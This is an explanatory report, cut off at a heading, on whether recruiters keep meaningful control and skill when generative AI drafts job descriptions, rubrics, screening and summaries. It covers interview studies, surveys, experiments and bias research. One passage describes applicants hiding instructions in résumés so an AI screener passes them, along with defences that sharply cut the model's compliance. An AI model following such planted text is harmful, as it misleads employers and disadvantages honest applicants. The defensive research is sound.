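# Human oversight in AI-assisted hiring: recruiters' sense of control and the risk of deskilling

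## Recruiting work and where generative AI enters it

Recruiters, who work in-house or at an outside agency, find and screen candidates for a job and present them to the hiring manager. The hiring manager will lead the new employee and usually makes the final choice. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, both have had easy access to generative AI, which produces text or other content on request, and to hiring tools built on it. Scholars and policymakers mostly recommend that these systems assist people and leave the decision to them. The debate about human oversight in hiring is about whether people still make the decision in practice, and whether those who work this way keep the skill to notice when the AI is wrong.

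### One vacancy, five stages

*Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026), an interview study of 22 recruiting professionals in the United States, divides the recruitment pipeline into job design, sourcing, screening, interviewing and offer. To see who does what, suppose a software company with 300 employees needs an account manager for its largest customers.

Job design comes first. The hiring manager, here the head of sales, decides what the new person will be responsible for. The recruiter turns this into a job description, an advertisement, interview questions and a rubric, a list of criteria with weights or levels that interviewers use to score candidates. Generative AI can draft all of these. One recruitment director told Surati and colleagues that his team transcribes its conversation with the hiring manager, has Google's Gemini sort the transcript into themes, and then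 uses AI to generate the questions and rubrics. A chatbot can also fill in what the recruiter does not know about the job. For *Hiring Tomorrow's Talents*, Banh, Rex and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 HR specialists at five companies headquartered in German-speaking countries. One said that recruiters don't know the specific requirements of every role. A chatbot's draft spares them some back-and-forth with the department, but some of the requirements for the account manager may then come from the model instead of the head of sales, who would otherwise have had to spell them out.

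Next the recruiter looks for candidates. Sourcing is either inbound (advertising the job and waiting for applications) or outbound (approaching people who have not applied). For outbound sourcing, recruiters traditionally search a database of profiles with a Boolean query, such as "account manager" AND software NOT intern. Recruiters now ask ChatGPT to write these queries and use AI to write messages to the people they find. Software could already search and filter candidate databases with AI before ChatGPT existed.

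At the screening stage, the recruiter compares applications with the job's requirements and draws up a shortlist. *Better Together* (2025), a study with two experiments on AI-led interviews, says that recruiters conventionally have the application materials and a score for how well the keywords in a résumé match the position. The length of the shortlist depends on how many interview slots are free. If 300 people apply to be the account manager and there are ten slots, the recruiter rejects 290 at this stage, and the head of sales may never hear of them. Generative AI can summarise each résumé, sort the applications, or estimate how well an applicant matches the job. One recruiter in the study by Surati and colleagues asks ChatGPT for the percentage match between a résumé and the job description.

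Candidates who get through go on to interviews, often several rounds, with the recruiter, the hiring manager and sometimes other teams. An AI note-taker can record and transcribe the conversation. Afterwards the recruiter can ask it for everything the candidate said about pay, or for a summary of the candidate's experience with large corporate clients, and paste the answer into a scorecard. A colleague who missed the interview, such as the head of sales, may learn about it only from that summary. Some employers have an AI conduct an interview alone. In *Better Together*, this happens before the recruiter reviews the applications, so the recruiter can read a report on the interview while drawing up the shortlist.

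The last stage is the offer. The head of sales picks one of the finalists, and the company offers her the job. Surati and colleagues reviewed the AI features of common hiring software and found applications at each of the first four stages but none for extending the offer. AI is therefore least visible at the step most people mean by "the hiring decision", though it is harder to tell how much the four earlier stages have already determined the outcome.

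### Kinds of tool

"AI in hiring" covers products that differ a good deal in how much a person has to do before anything happens.

A general chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Microsoft's Copilot responds only when the recruiter types a request, and the recruiter usually has to paste in the résumé or job description as well. These chatbots were the most common tools among the people Surati and colleagues interviewed. According to the list of tools each participant actively used, 18 of the 22 used at least one general chatbot, and 14 used ChatGPT.

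Many employers also use an applicant tracking system, which is software for storing, filtering and moving applications. Examples from the study include Greenhouse, Ashby, Bullhorn and iCIMS. Their makers have added AI features for several stages of hiring, so a recruiter can see AI output while handling an application without having decided to consult an AI.

Other products serve a single stage. Note-takers belong here, as do the video-interview platforms Willo and Hirevue and the search tool Juicebox.

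Agents are systems that carry out a series of steps with little human intervention. A senior recruiter in the study used one that screened applications and approved about 15% of them by itself. Surati and colleagues classify Eightfold and Covey as agentic software, but they also mark agentic functions in the applicant tracking systems Gem and iCIMS, and in LinkedIn Recruiter and Juicebox. An employer could therefore acquire an agent without intending to. This matters for oversight because a recruiter sees each answer a chatbot gives but may see only the candidates an agent has passed.

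### How many employers use AI in recruiting

The best current figures for the United States come from *The State of AI in HR 2026* (SHRM, 2026), which reports a December 2025 survey of HR professionals by the Society for Human Resource Management, their professional association. It found that 39% of their organisations used AI somewhere in HR and 27% used it in recruiting, more than in any other area of HR. Sixty percent of employers with at least 5,000 staff used AI in HR, compared with 35% of those with 100 to 499 staff, the size bracket of the software company above, and 33% of those with fewer than 100.

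These numbers are rough. They cover AI of every kind, including older software that only matches keywords or schedules interviews. SHRM did not weight the sample to match the population of employers, and it gives the sample size as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. An earlier SHRM survey, from February 2025, put AI use in HR at 43%. Because neither sample was weighted, the difference is not evidence of a decline, but it hardly suggests a surge during 2025 either.

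The earlier survey, *2025 Talent Trends* (SHRM, 2025), is more useful on what employers do with AI. Among organisations that used it for recruiting, 66% used it to write job descriptions, 44% to screen résumés, 32% to automate candidate searches, 31% to customise job postings and 29% to communicate with applicants. Drafting job descriptions was still the most common use in the December data, reported in SHRM's *2026 Recruiting Executives*, and 92% of the recruiting executives surveyed expected the practice to spread. The most common use of AI in recruiting therefore comes at the start of the pipeline, far from the final choice of candidate.

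British figures are patchier. Recruiter (2025), a trade magazine, reported a survey by the Recruitment & Employment Confederation in which 41% of UK recruitment businesses used AI and about a third had no plans to. The survey comes from the confederation's 2023/24 report, so it is dated. Among charity recruiters surveyed by the job board CharityJob (2026), the share who had ever used AI in recruitment rose from 16% in 2025 to 30% in 2026.

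Vendors report much higher AI use. Hirevue's *2026 Global AI in Hiring Report* (2026), which surveyed over 3,100 hiring managers worldwide, reports that 77% of HR teams use AI weekly or daily. SHRM's nearest equivalent is 55%, the share of HR professionals who use AI at least weekly in organisations that have already adopted it. SHRM's figures deserve more weight for the United States because Hirevue sells AI hiring software and the two surveys asked different people.

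### The interviews by Surati, Bellini and Black

Surveys of this kind count users but do not show how recruiters work with the output, so the interviews by Surati and colleagues are important to this debate. The three New York University researchers interviewed recruiters between September and December 2025 to learn how far they feel in control of their decisions, whether they chose to adopt AI or had to, and how AI has changed their work.

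The researchers messaged 560 people in the United States through LinkedIn, starting from active job advertisements. Forty-one expressed interest and 19 took part. One acquaintance and two referrals brought the total to 22. Participants had to work in HR or recruitment, or play a significant part in running a small business. They also had to have used generative AI for hiring in their current role or one that had ended within the previous eight months. They came from eight sectors, including technology, healthcare, manufacturing and nonprofits. Some were far removed from day-to-day recruiting, including a chief executive, a chief operating officer and four directors of recruitment. Sixteen people gave their years of experience, which ranged from 1 to 27. Only three of them had fewer than five years, so the study's findings about junior recruiters rest on very few people.

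Each interview lasted about an hour over Zoom. The researchers asked participants to reconstruct their most recent hire, since people recall a specific event better than their general habits. They then analysed the transcripts by theme, labelling passages with short codes and looking for patterns across them. They started with 14 codes from their research questions and earlier literature, added 67 from a close reading of two transcripts, and refined the 81 down to 54. To check that they applied the codes consistently, they calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between coders on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They reached 0.80, which indicates good agreement between the researchers but doesn't show whether participants described their own work accurately.

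The researchers also reviewed the hiring tools' AI features, sorting them by pipeline stage and function. They list five functions that no participant explicitly mentioned using: AI-led interviews, interview scoring, interview feedback, AI-led screening and candidate filtering. The last two are hard to reconcile with the interviews, in which one recruiter described an internal AI tool as "basically like a filter" and another relied on the screening agent described above. Because no participant explicitly mentioned using AI-led interviews or interview scoring, the study's evidence mostly concerns AI that prepares material for people to judge, with little about AI that conducts or grades interviews.

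Surati and colleagues believe theirs is the first study to interview recruiters about their use of generative AI across the hiring pipeline. Banh and colleagues had asked recruiters about generative AI two years earlier, but focused more on what the tools might do for recruiters than on how recruiters already used them.

The researchers acknowledge some limits. Participants spoke from memory, three withheld details because of company policy, and all of them worked in the United States. The study's design creates other limits that matter more here. Everyone in the sample had already used generative AI and volunteered to discuss it, so recruiters who refuse to use it are missing. Nobody tested the participants' skills before or after they took up AI, or checked how their hires turned out. The evidence of deskilling (losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a tool does the work that would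 have exercised it) is therefore what recruiters said about themselves and their colleagues, as interpreted by the researchers. The interview guide also asked directly whether participants felt they had lost skills, and the researchers worded their questions on deskilling to make it easier to admit. That was a sensible way to reduce embarrassment, but it may also have encouraged some people to agree. Twenty-two interviews cannot show how common any of this is among recruiters in general. The tools also date from late 2025, and this field changes quickly.

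The study is still informative. Interviews are a good way to find out that a practice exists and how it works, but a poor way to establish how often something happens or what it causes. A survey could hardly have uncovered how the recruitment director went from transcript to rubric.

### The argument in four premises

Surati and colleagues conclude that recruiters felt in control while AI shaped the material they judged with, that the gains in efficiency were marginal, and that those gains came at a high cost in deskilling, which puts meaningful oversight at risk. Meaningful oversight here is review by a person who has the authority, information, competence and time to change the outcome, and who uses them. The gain that counts is the net one: the time AI saves, minus the time people spend on prompting, checking, correcting and handling the extra work it causes. If recruiters' present use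 of generative AI is a bad bargain on these grounds, four things have to be true:

1. Using generative AI costs recruiters skill.
2. Meaningful oversight of AI in hiring needs that skill.
3. Such oversight is worth having, because it makes hiring better or fairer than it would otherwise be.
4. The net efficiency gains are worth less than the skill and oversight that employers lose.

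## Feeling in control and having control

In interviews, Surati and colleagues asked recruiters how far they felt "still in control of the final decision", as opposed to the system guiding or constraining their choices. The researchers report that recruiters overwhelmingly felt that they alone were in control. If recruiters do have this control, much of the worry about oversight no longer applies.

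The wording probably made that answer easier to give, since AI is least visible at the final decision. The researchers were interested more broadly in the capacity of a person or group to shape decision-making, which they call behavioural agency. A recruiter can feel in control of the final decision but have little behavioural agency in the earlier steps.

### Four things recruiters call control

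Recruiters who talk about control may mean any of four things. Felt control is a recruiter's belief that they determine the outcome. Formal authority is the right, under the employer's rules, to make or reverse the decision. Responsibility means having to answer for a hire that goes badly. Actual influence is how much the outcome would have changed if the recruiter had judged differently.

Feeling in control and having control often go together, but they don't have to. At the software company that needs an account manager, the head of sales has the formal authority to choose. If she always hires whomever the recruiter ranks first, the recruiter has most of the influence over the hire, despite having no authority to make it. If the new account manager turns out to have invented a client, the recruiter may have to answer for it, even if no reasonable check would have caught the lie. The head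 of sales may still feel in control because she approved the offer.

Behavioural agency is closest to actual influence, but it is a capacity that people can have without using. For example, a recruiter who could open the folder of rejected applications but never does has some unused power over those candidates' chances.

AI used early in hiring can influence a decision that people formally make later. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, describes a field experiment in which Jabarian and Henkel compared 53,660 applications randomly assigned to either an AI interviewer or a human one. Human recruiters kept the authority to evaluate and hire in both groups, yet the AI interviews led to more offers. In this case the influence looks like an improvement, since more people also started the job and stayed in the short run.

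### What recruiters say about their control

A talent acquisition specialist with 13 years of experience told Surati and colleagues, "I'm the deciding factor, right?" The recruitment director whose team uses Gemini to prepare questions and rubrics said they don't use AI for any "real decisions in hiring", but also that they use it in all the supporting functions "around the picking" and a little in the picking itself. His first statement is true only if "real decisions" means the final choice.

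Other participants thought the AI's work was too minor to count as deciding. The recruiter who asks ChatGPT for the percentage match between a résumé and a job description called the result "a helpful tip". Another recruiter uses her office's internal AI tool for the first screening, which is the whole decision for the applicants the tool removes. She compared it to a filter that saves her from wasting time, and said she doesn't necessarily have to double-check whom it removes, because she trusts it.

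One senior recruiter's AI agent approves about 15% of applications by itself, and she said she can "almost blindly" move these candidates on to an interview. She still felt in control because, as she saw it, she is the one responsible and "the bot is only gonna do what I tell the bot to do".

Surati and colleagues see a gap between how much control participants believed they had and how they worked. They suggest that the gap comes partly from participants' conviction that AI *should* not make final decisions, which may have influenced how they described what it does. This explanation is plausible, but interviews can't establish it.

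Some participants probably did have the control they claimed, since refusing to use a tool for a task is one of the clearest ways to exercise control. The specialist who called herself the deciding factor also said she doesn't trust AI at all for screening, and a colleague in the same line of work wanted no AI in interviews.

Experimental evidence also suggests that people can judge their own contribution fairly well. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) reports an experiment in which participants used automated aids for a detection task. It compares each person's measured contribution with a theoretical optimum and with the person's own estimate. Participants judged their marginal contribution with each aid quite accurately. On average, they also contributed about as much as the theory recommended, except when people who were bad at the task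 had a much better aid.

This result counts against any general claim that the feeling of control is an illusion. But recruiters are in a harder position than the participants, because a hire involves several people and stages, and a recruiter who never looks at the applications her filter removed has little evidence of how much the filter contributed. If using AI also makes recruiters less skilled, they move closer to the one situation in which people's contributions were far from optimal.

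### Does responsibility give control?

The senior recruiter's reasoning about her agent amounts to a short argument:

1. I am responsible for the result of the screening.
2. The agent does only what I tell it to do.
3. Therefore, I am in control of the screening.

The first statement may well be true, but it doesn't support the conclusion. People regularly answer for things they did not control. An agency recruiter, for example, has to apologise to the client when a candidate accepts a rival offer the night before they were due to start.

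The recruiter may be reasoning that it is unfair to hold people responsible for what they can't control, so she must have control because her employer holds her responsible. Fairness would be a reason for the employer to give her control or stop blaming her, but it does not show that she has control. Responsibility could also lead to control, because expecting blame for a bad shortlist gives her a motive to check the agent's work. However, she describes moving the candidates on almost blindly, so the motive does not seem to have had much effect.

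Her second statement supports her case better, because if the agent did only what she told it, she could determine the shortlist by choosing the instructions. But instructions leave a lot open. If she tells the agent to approve applicants who have managed large corporate accounts, she hasn't said whether a consultant who looked after two banks counts, and the agent will produce an answer anyway. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) describe delegation as assigning a task together with responsibilities and limits on authority. They point out that a language model is useful for screening because it can interpret varied evidence, but that the same flexibility makes its judgements harder for an organisation to govern.

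Applicants sometimes give the model instructions too, by embedding text in their résumés to make an AI screener pass them. Roy and colleagues tested four language models and found that clear permission rules, combined with separating résumé text from instructions, could cut the risk of the model following such text from about 96% to below 6%. Whether the senior recruiter's agent follows only her instructions therefore depends partly on how its maker built it, which she may be unable to check.

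She was talking about the 15% of candidates whom the agent approves. They go on to an interview, where a person can notice a mistake. If the agent wrongly rejects one of the other 85%, no later stage will reveal it. Moving approved candidates forward without checking them is therefore less worrying, provided that someone checks some of the rejected ones.

### Delegating to software as to a junior colleague

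A better defence, which does not depend on responsibility, is that recruiters configure the tool, can stop it, and delegate to it as they would to a junior colleague. A director of recruitment does not read every application. If he gives a new recruiter 300 résumés and a list of requirements and gets 45 back, few people would say he has lost control of hiring. By this argument, it should not matter if software does the sorting instead.

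This argument shows that a recruiter can keep control of a shortlist without reading every application. But the director keeps control of the new recruiter's work by doing several things, perhaps without much thought, that a recruiter who delegates to software has to do on purpose.

A recruiter who delegates screening to a colleague and discusses difficult cases with him learns the criteria he applies, including the unwritten ones. With software, a recruiter may know what she typed and still not know how the tool applies it. *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice* (Li, Lassiter and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from 2020 interviews with 15 recruiters and HR professionals about earlier kinds of AI. A sourcer with 22 years of experience trained a search tool by "liking" the profiles he wanted more of. After he had liked a number of people from Google, the tool stopped showing him anyone who didn't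 work there. He had not intended this and had no precise way to correct it.

The director also looks at a sample of the new recruiter's results, including the unsuccessful ones, so he would notice if she rejected everyone with a gap in their employment history. And he can reverse her decisions while it still makes a difference. Once an employer has sent the rejection emails, a recruiter may still have the formal power to change her mind, but using it has little effect.

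A recruiter who knows the criteria, samples the results and can reverse them keeps roughly as much control when she delegates to software as when she delegates to a person. Being able to switch the tool off is not enough, because she first has to find out that something is wrong. The recruiter who doesn't double-check her filter seems to lack at least the sampling. Comparing the filter to a junior colleague doesn't help her case, since a director who never looked at his junior's rejections would also have given up control over them.

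### Six hundred applicants for one job

An article in the trade publication Chief Talent Officer gives the example of a job that attracts 600 applicants. AI screening software ranks them and removes the 450 it rates as poor matches, so the hiring manager sees only 150. She interviews eight and offers one the job.

A human made the final decision, but the manager turned down 142 of the 592 people who did not get an interview. Assuming that nobody opened the removed applications, no person saw those of the other 450 (76%).

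The definition of actual influence suggests a test for each step: if the person involved had judged differently, what could have changed?

| Step | Who or what does the sorting | What a different human judgement could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the criteria | Whoever configures the tool | Which applicants are among the 150 |
| From 600 to 150 | The tool | Nothing, unless someone opens the 450 |
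| From 150 to 8 | The hiring manager | Which of the 150 get an interview |
| From 8 to 1 | The hiring manager | Which of the eight gets the offer |

The manager has influence at the last two steps. She could have interviewed any of the 150 applicants and hired any of the eight, though the tool's ranking may affect whose application she reads most carefully. She has no influence over the other 450. The recruiter is most likely to have had influence at the step in the first row, where the criteria were set. She had some influence over all 600 applicants if she thought hard about the criteria and set them herself, but much less if she approved an AI's draft after a glance.

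However, the tool may have changed the outcome for only some of the 450 applicants it rejected. Suppose 430 of them lacked an essential qualification. A competent recruiter would have rejected them too, so the tool only saved her the reading. It changed the outcome for the other 20, whom she would have kept. Nobody can tell from the 150 remaining applications whether there were 20 such people or none.

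Reading a modest random sample of the removed applications would help a good deal. If the recruiter read 45, she would have about an 88% chance of coming across at least one of the 20, though she would still have to recognise that the candidate was good.

Without such checks, recruiters have to guess how often strong applicants are rejected. HRreview's *AI hiring tools ‘risk filtering out top talent’ as recruiters raise concerns* reports a survey by the job site CV-Library in which 27% of recruiters said strong applications are being filtered out before the interview stage. In a 2022 SHRM survey cited by Chief Talent Officer, 19% of organisations using automation or AI tools said they had overlooked or excluded qualified applicants or employees. Both figures are hard to interpret because recruiters who never open the filtered-out applications have few ways of discovering such mistakes.

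The same article proposes a four-level scale for how much influence an employer gives AI over a decision. At the lowest level, *assist*, the AI helps a person do the work, for example by summarising interview notes. At *inform*, it supplies analysis for a person to weigh. At *recommend*, it proposes an action or a ranking, such as a shortlist. At *determine*, its output takes effect unless someone steps in, as with an automatic rejection. In the example, the tool's ranking of the 150 for the manager is a recommendation, but the tool determines what happens to the 450.

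An employer can move up this scale without anyone deciding to. A tool starts by summarising résumés and then ranks them. Because there are too many applications, someone sets a cut-off so that recruiters see only the top quarter. Later the cut-off triggers rejection emails. Each change saves time, and nobody is asked whether software should reject most applicants. Automatic filtering was common before generative AI spread. In the 2022 SHRM survey, 64% of HR professionals said their automation or AI tools automatically filtered out unqualified applicants.

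The article describes its scale as a management framework and not a validated instrument. One weakness relevant here is that the scale classifies a tool mainly by the kind of output it produces, but the output's influence depends on what people do with it. If the senior recruiter forwards everyone her agent approves, the agent's recommendation has in practice become a determination. The scale also puts drafting a job description at the lowest level, although the requirements in that draft can affect every later step.

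### Recruiters who knowingly overrule AI

Studies of earlier AI give a more reassuring picture of recruiters' autonomy. In *How Process Experts Enable and Constrain Fairness in AI-Driven Hiring*, Fernandez Cruz (2024) interviewed 42 American recruiters between October 2020 and August 2021. All handled high volumes of applications and used AI tools to search for candidates. Many deliberately departed from the tools' suggestions, relying on what they knew about the employer. They left out candidates the software had ranked highly and added others it had missed. Fernandez Cruz calls this "algoactivism", meaning workers' efforts to temper the effects of algorithms on their work.

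These recruiters clearly had real influence, though they did not always use it well. One legal recruiter said she would not send her best candidate to a conservative law firm if the candidate's LinkedIn profile had a Black Lives Matter banner. However, the interview guide asked participants to describe a time when they disagreed with the tool's ranking or score, which encourages stories of independence, and nobody observed the recruiters at work.

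Six of the 42 recruiters used only the criteria listed in the job advertisement. Some knew little about the firm they were recruiting for, and some had hiring managers who gave them strict guidelines. This suggests that recruiters need to know the job and have some freedom to use that knowledge before they can disagree with a tool.

Li and colleagues found that some recruiters worked around the software. One technical recruiter used ordinary Boolean searches and reordered the results to "skirt" the AI functions, because she had often hired people who looked like a 75% or 80% fit on paper and then did well. But she noticed that websites were removing the manual search options she relied on. A sourcer once let a candidate skip an assessment that his company required, and said the candidate was the best hire he had made.

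The same study found that recruiters had much less independence when software scored applicants. One HR analyst said that his team rarely reviewed those in the bottom tiers. This contrast suggests that the stage of hiring matters as well as the type of AI. In sourcing, a recruiter can run her own search and compare the results, but in screening, checking the software's ranking means reviewing the low-ranked applicants, which is the work the employer bought the software to avoid.

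Two other studies cover a mixture of earlier and generative AI. In the master's thesis *Human Resource Professionals’ Perceptions of Adopting Artificial Intelligence in the Recruitment Process* (Nguyen, 2025), ten HR professionals in New Zealand described mostly earlier tools, though three also used ChatGPT or Copilot. They saw AI as a helper and insisted that human judgement come first. One said that AI had no part in the selection criteria, but also that the system ranks applicants and scores each out of five. Dutta and Adsule (2026) interviewed 31 recruiting specialists for *Machines/humans agentic impacts on recruitment and selection practices across organizational contexts* and found that the balance between people and technology varies with an organisation's circumstances. A single verdict on recruiters' control is therefore unlikely to fit every employer.

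Generative AI may nonetheless be harder to overrule than the earlier tools. *Who hired this bot?* (2025), an article from the German research institute HIIG, distinguishes generative AI from discriminative AI, which predicts and classifies. It quotes a recruiting manager who had used AI to prepare an interview guide and thought the result was great, but then almost forgot to ask what the candidate was looking for in a new employer because the AI had not generated that question. A recruiter who thinks a candidate's ranking is too low can move the candidate up, but to catch a missing question, the manager needed an independent idea of what the interview was supposed to find out.

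## How AI-written job descriptions, rubrics and summaries shape a decision

When the recruiting manager almost forgot to ask what the candidate wanted, the problem was the list of questions, not how the manager judged the answers. Framing means setting the criteria, questions and information that someone later uses to make a decision. It can change who gets the job even if everyone who judges the candidates is careful and free to disagree.

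### From a phone call to a scorecard

Suppose the head of sales at the software company spends half an hour on the phone describing the account manager she needs to the recruiter. AI then turns a transcript of the call into themes, and the themes into hiring materials, as it does in the team of the recruitment director who uses Gemini. Each step can change what she asked for.

The themes come first. She talks about product demonstrations six times, because the last account manager was bad at them, and says once that the new one must be able to give a large customer bad news. If asked, she would say that being able to give bad news matters more. A list of themes may still give most of the space to demonstrations, or leave out bad news altogether.

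The main risk in the job description is that the model will add requirements. She did not mention a degree or years of experience, but job advertisements often ask for both, so a model may well add them. People without a degree may then not apply, and nobody at the company will know who they were.

The interview questions determine what evidence the company collects. If none of them covers how a candidate handles bad news, the interviewers will have to score that ability from a general impression or leave it unscored.

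The rubric needs weights, but the head of sales never mentioned percentages, so any percentages in the draft come from the model. Leaving them out still sets weights, because adding up unweighted scores treats all the criteria as equally important.

After the interview, AI condenses an hour of conversation into a few paragraphs. If the recruiter asks the AI only about experience with large clients, the summary will probably omit the candidate's explanation of why he left his last job. Wording also matters, because "managed" implies more responsibility than "helped to manage".

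The interviews by Surati and colleagues suggest that people often change little of what AI produces. The director said of Gemini's output that "we don't have to do too much beyond that". Another director of recruitment, with 15 years of experience, described a similar process in which AI finds patterns among the people his team has been talking to and builds an ideal profile from them. The job description and an "ideal interview plan" are based on that profile. He acknowledged that this affects decisions, "because you are going to lean on it".

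A talent acquisition specialist uses a note-taking tool to summarise each candidate's answers, and he puts the summary in the file for the hiring manager. The full transcripts are there too, but "it's very uncommon that someone will actually go and review them". An omission is likely to go unnoticed, because the hiring manager has little reason to search a transcript for something she doesn't know is missing.

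Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" of hiring. They mean that it organises the framework and information people use to make decisions, and that people do not notice how it shapes their behaviour. "Invisible" needs some qualification, because these recruiters knew they were using AI and had often typed the request themselves. But they could easily miss which parts of the result came from the model and what difference those parts made.

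The director gave the clearest example of such a miss. His team used an AI-generated rubric without reviewing it, and later asked him whether they should have asked candidates about one of the items. He told them it shouldn't have been in the rubric. It was item seven, neither the first nor the last, and they hadn't noticed it. Surati and colleagues write that the rubric led to inappropriate candidate rankings, but the director doesn't describe the rankings in the passage they quote.

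### When the weights pick the winner

A rubric can change how candidates rank. For example, two finalists for the account manager job have been through the same interviews. On a ten-point scale, the interviewers give candidate A 9 for technical skill and 5 for communication, and candidate B 6 for technical skill and 9 for communication. Each candidate's total is the sum of each score multiplied by its weight.

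| Weight of technical skill / communication | Candidate A | Candidate B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 30% | 7.8 | 6.9 | A |
| 40% / 60% | 6.6 | 7.8 | B |

The interviewers' scores are the same in both rows. A comes first only if technical skill counts for more than about 57% of the total, so a fairly small change in the weights can change who wins. If the head of sales thinks the two skills matter equally, B should win by 7.5 to 7.0. If she keeps a draft rubric that gives technical skill 60% and the other skill 40%, A wins by 7.4 to 7.2.

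An unnecessary item can do the same. Suppose the model adds "knowledge of the healthcare sector" at 20% and divides the remaining 80% between the two skills in the ratio 70 to 30. The interviewers asked no questions about healthcare, so they score it on impression, giving A 3 and B 8. B then overtakes A by 7.1 to 6.8.

A rubric's weights don't always affect the decision. If one candidate scores at least as well as the other on every criterion, no set of weights can put the other ahead. A hiring manager may also ignore the totals and choose the person she prefers. The rubric has the most influence when the finalists have different strengths and the company takes the totals seriously, which is also when people are most likely to want a rubric's help.

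### An experiment with AI-drafted job posts

The best causal evidence on the effects of AI drafts in practice comes from the start of the hiring process, in an experiment that Wiles and Horton (2024) describe in *More, but Worse*. In June and July 2023, a large online marketplace for remote work randomly divided 181,962 newly registered employers into two groups. One group wrote their first job post as usual, while the other could describe the job in a sentence or two and receive a full draft from a language model, which MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts* identifies as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

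One employer wanted someone to make an Excel database showing how often a search term appeared in a list of business media. The draft repeated the task and then listed an ideal candidate's skills, including three the employer hadn't mentioned: the ability to work with large data sets, attention to detail and time management. These additions are fairly harmless, but an applicant or recruiter reading the post couldn't tell them from the employer's own requirements.

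Three quarters of the posts in the group with access to AI began with an AI-written draft. The page included instructions for employers to review the text and make it their own, but few changed it much. Wiles and Horton measured the overlap between each draft and the published post on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Among employers who chose the AI draft, the average was 0.89. They also generated drafts for employers in the control group, who never saw them, and the overlap between those drafts and the published posts was about 0.3. Employers could click a button to have the AI add more details, but they used it for only 2% of posts.

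The drafts changed the requirements. Software posts in the group with access to AI listed about 0.3 more skills on average than the control group's 4.5, while administrative posts listed about 0.4 fewer than the control group's 4.8. The posts also became more alike. Wiles and Horton converted each post into numbers that represent its meaning and compared it with all the others. Access to AI raised the average similarity by a tenth of the gap between the most distinctive and most generic posts. MIT Sloan gives the example of a post that asks for an experienced go-getter with a background in software engineering instead of four years' experience with the programming languages Python and Julia.

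Published posts in the group with access to AI were 18% less likely to lead to a hire, but this does not prove that AI framing damages hiring. The drafts also made employers about 20% more likely to publish a post, and some of the additional employers had little intention of hiring. In the control group, 24.8% of employers published a post and 19.2% of those posts led to a hire. With access to AI, the figures were 30.4% and 15.7%. About 4.8% of all employers in each group therefore hired someone. The figures would be the same if the extra posts had produced no hires and AI had done no harm to the rest.

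Wiles and Horton believe that both causes contributed, and they cite the more generic text as evidence. That is reasonable, but the experiment is much better evidence that employers publish AI's framing almost unchanged than that the framing altered who got hired. They found no sign that the posts attracted less experienced applicants. The employers were also new to the marketplace, and many offered short jobs. A professional recruiter might edit more, although one who doesn't know the role well has less knowledge to draw on than an employer describing his own project.

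In a later version, *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (2025), Wiles and Horton report that posting rose by 19% and writing time fell by 44%. They estimate that the losses per post, including jobseekers' wasted time, were six times as large as the value of the time employers saved. Applicants could no longer treat a long, detailed post as a sign that the employer was serious.

In a plain-language account of their work, Wiles and Horton (2024) point to research suggesting that people sometimes accept AI suggestions that are worse than what they would have done by themselves. An optional draft may therefore leave an employer worse off, even though he can always delete it. Economists call the assumption that this can't happen free disposal.

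### The job description as an instruction to other software

A job description also affects how any AI the recruiter uses afterwards works, since she usually gives it the description along with the résumé. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites the psychologists Gaucher, Friesen and Kay (2011), who found that job advertisements divide into those with stereotypically masculine words, such as those about competition and dominance, and those with stereotypically feminine words about cooperation and support.

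AI models seem to respond to such differences. According to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), Sivakaminathan and Musi found that job descriptions in male-dominated fields emphasised leadership and technical expertise, and that ChatGPT reproduced this gendered framing when evaluating candidates. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) links the wording of 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government portal to the gender that several open-source models recommended for a callback.

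Other studies have found that models modestly favour women, so the wording of the job description may affect even the direction of the bias. If so, an employer who tests a screening tool with one job description can't assume that the result holds for the next. However, these studies used existing advertisements, so they don't show that AI drafting tools write more gendered descriptions than recruiters would.

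### Summaries of the same résumé

Summaries are easier to test than job descriptions, because researchers can change one detail of a résumé and compare the results. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) built 1,073 synthetic résumés, matched them with real job postings and gave each one eight names associated with different combinations of race and gender. Four models then wrote almost a million summaries. In each summary, three sentences gave facts from the résumé and a fourth explained how the applicant suited the job.

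The facts stayed largely the same when the name changed. The fourth sentence usually stayed the same too, but in a minority of cases it changed considerably, especially with the three open-source models. The output of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini varied hardly more when the name changed than when the researchers ran it again with the same name. In one example, Meta's Llama summarised the résumé of an applicant for a chief executive's job. Under an Asian woman's name, the applicant had "the ability to direct staff". Under a Black man's name, the same résumé yielded "staff management", which suggests that the applicant had already managed staff rather than just being able to.

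Nghiem and colleagues then had two AI models score the applicants' fit for the job from 1 to 10. They used summaries from Gemma, a Google model whose fourth sentences varied especially strongly. With only the fourth sentence as input, GPT-4o-mini's scores for the same applicant differed by at least two points between names in 14% of cases. With the whole summary, this happened in 5.9% of cases, about as often as with the résumé itself (5.4%). The facts in the first three sentences seem to cancel most of the effect.

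The rest of the summary only partly offsets the effect of the fourth sentence's wording. In the 10% of cases where that sentence varied most in how much initiative it attributed to the applicant, the full summary still produced gaps of two points or more 15.2% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the résumé. Copying only a closing verdict into a scorecard is riskier than passing on the entire summary, but how much riskier is unclear because no human recruiters took part. Recruiters might discount stock phrases that influence a model, or they might be swayed by them more than the model is.

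An earlier test points to a similarly modest effect. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared six models' summaries on measures such as reading time, positivity and subjectivity, after checking with HR staff that these were good proxies for their preferences. They found meaningful differences in up to 20% of their statistical comparisons by race and 3% by gender. Most of the bias in the system they studied came from the software that ranked applicants before the models summarised their résumés. An employer worried about discrimination should therefore probably check its ranking tool before its summaries.

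### Templates framed decisions too

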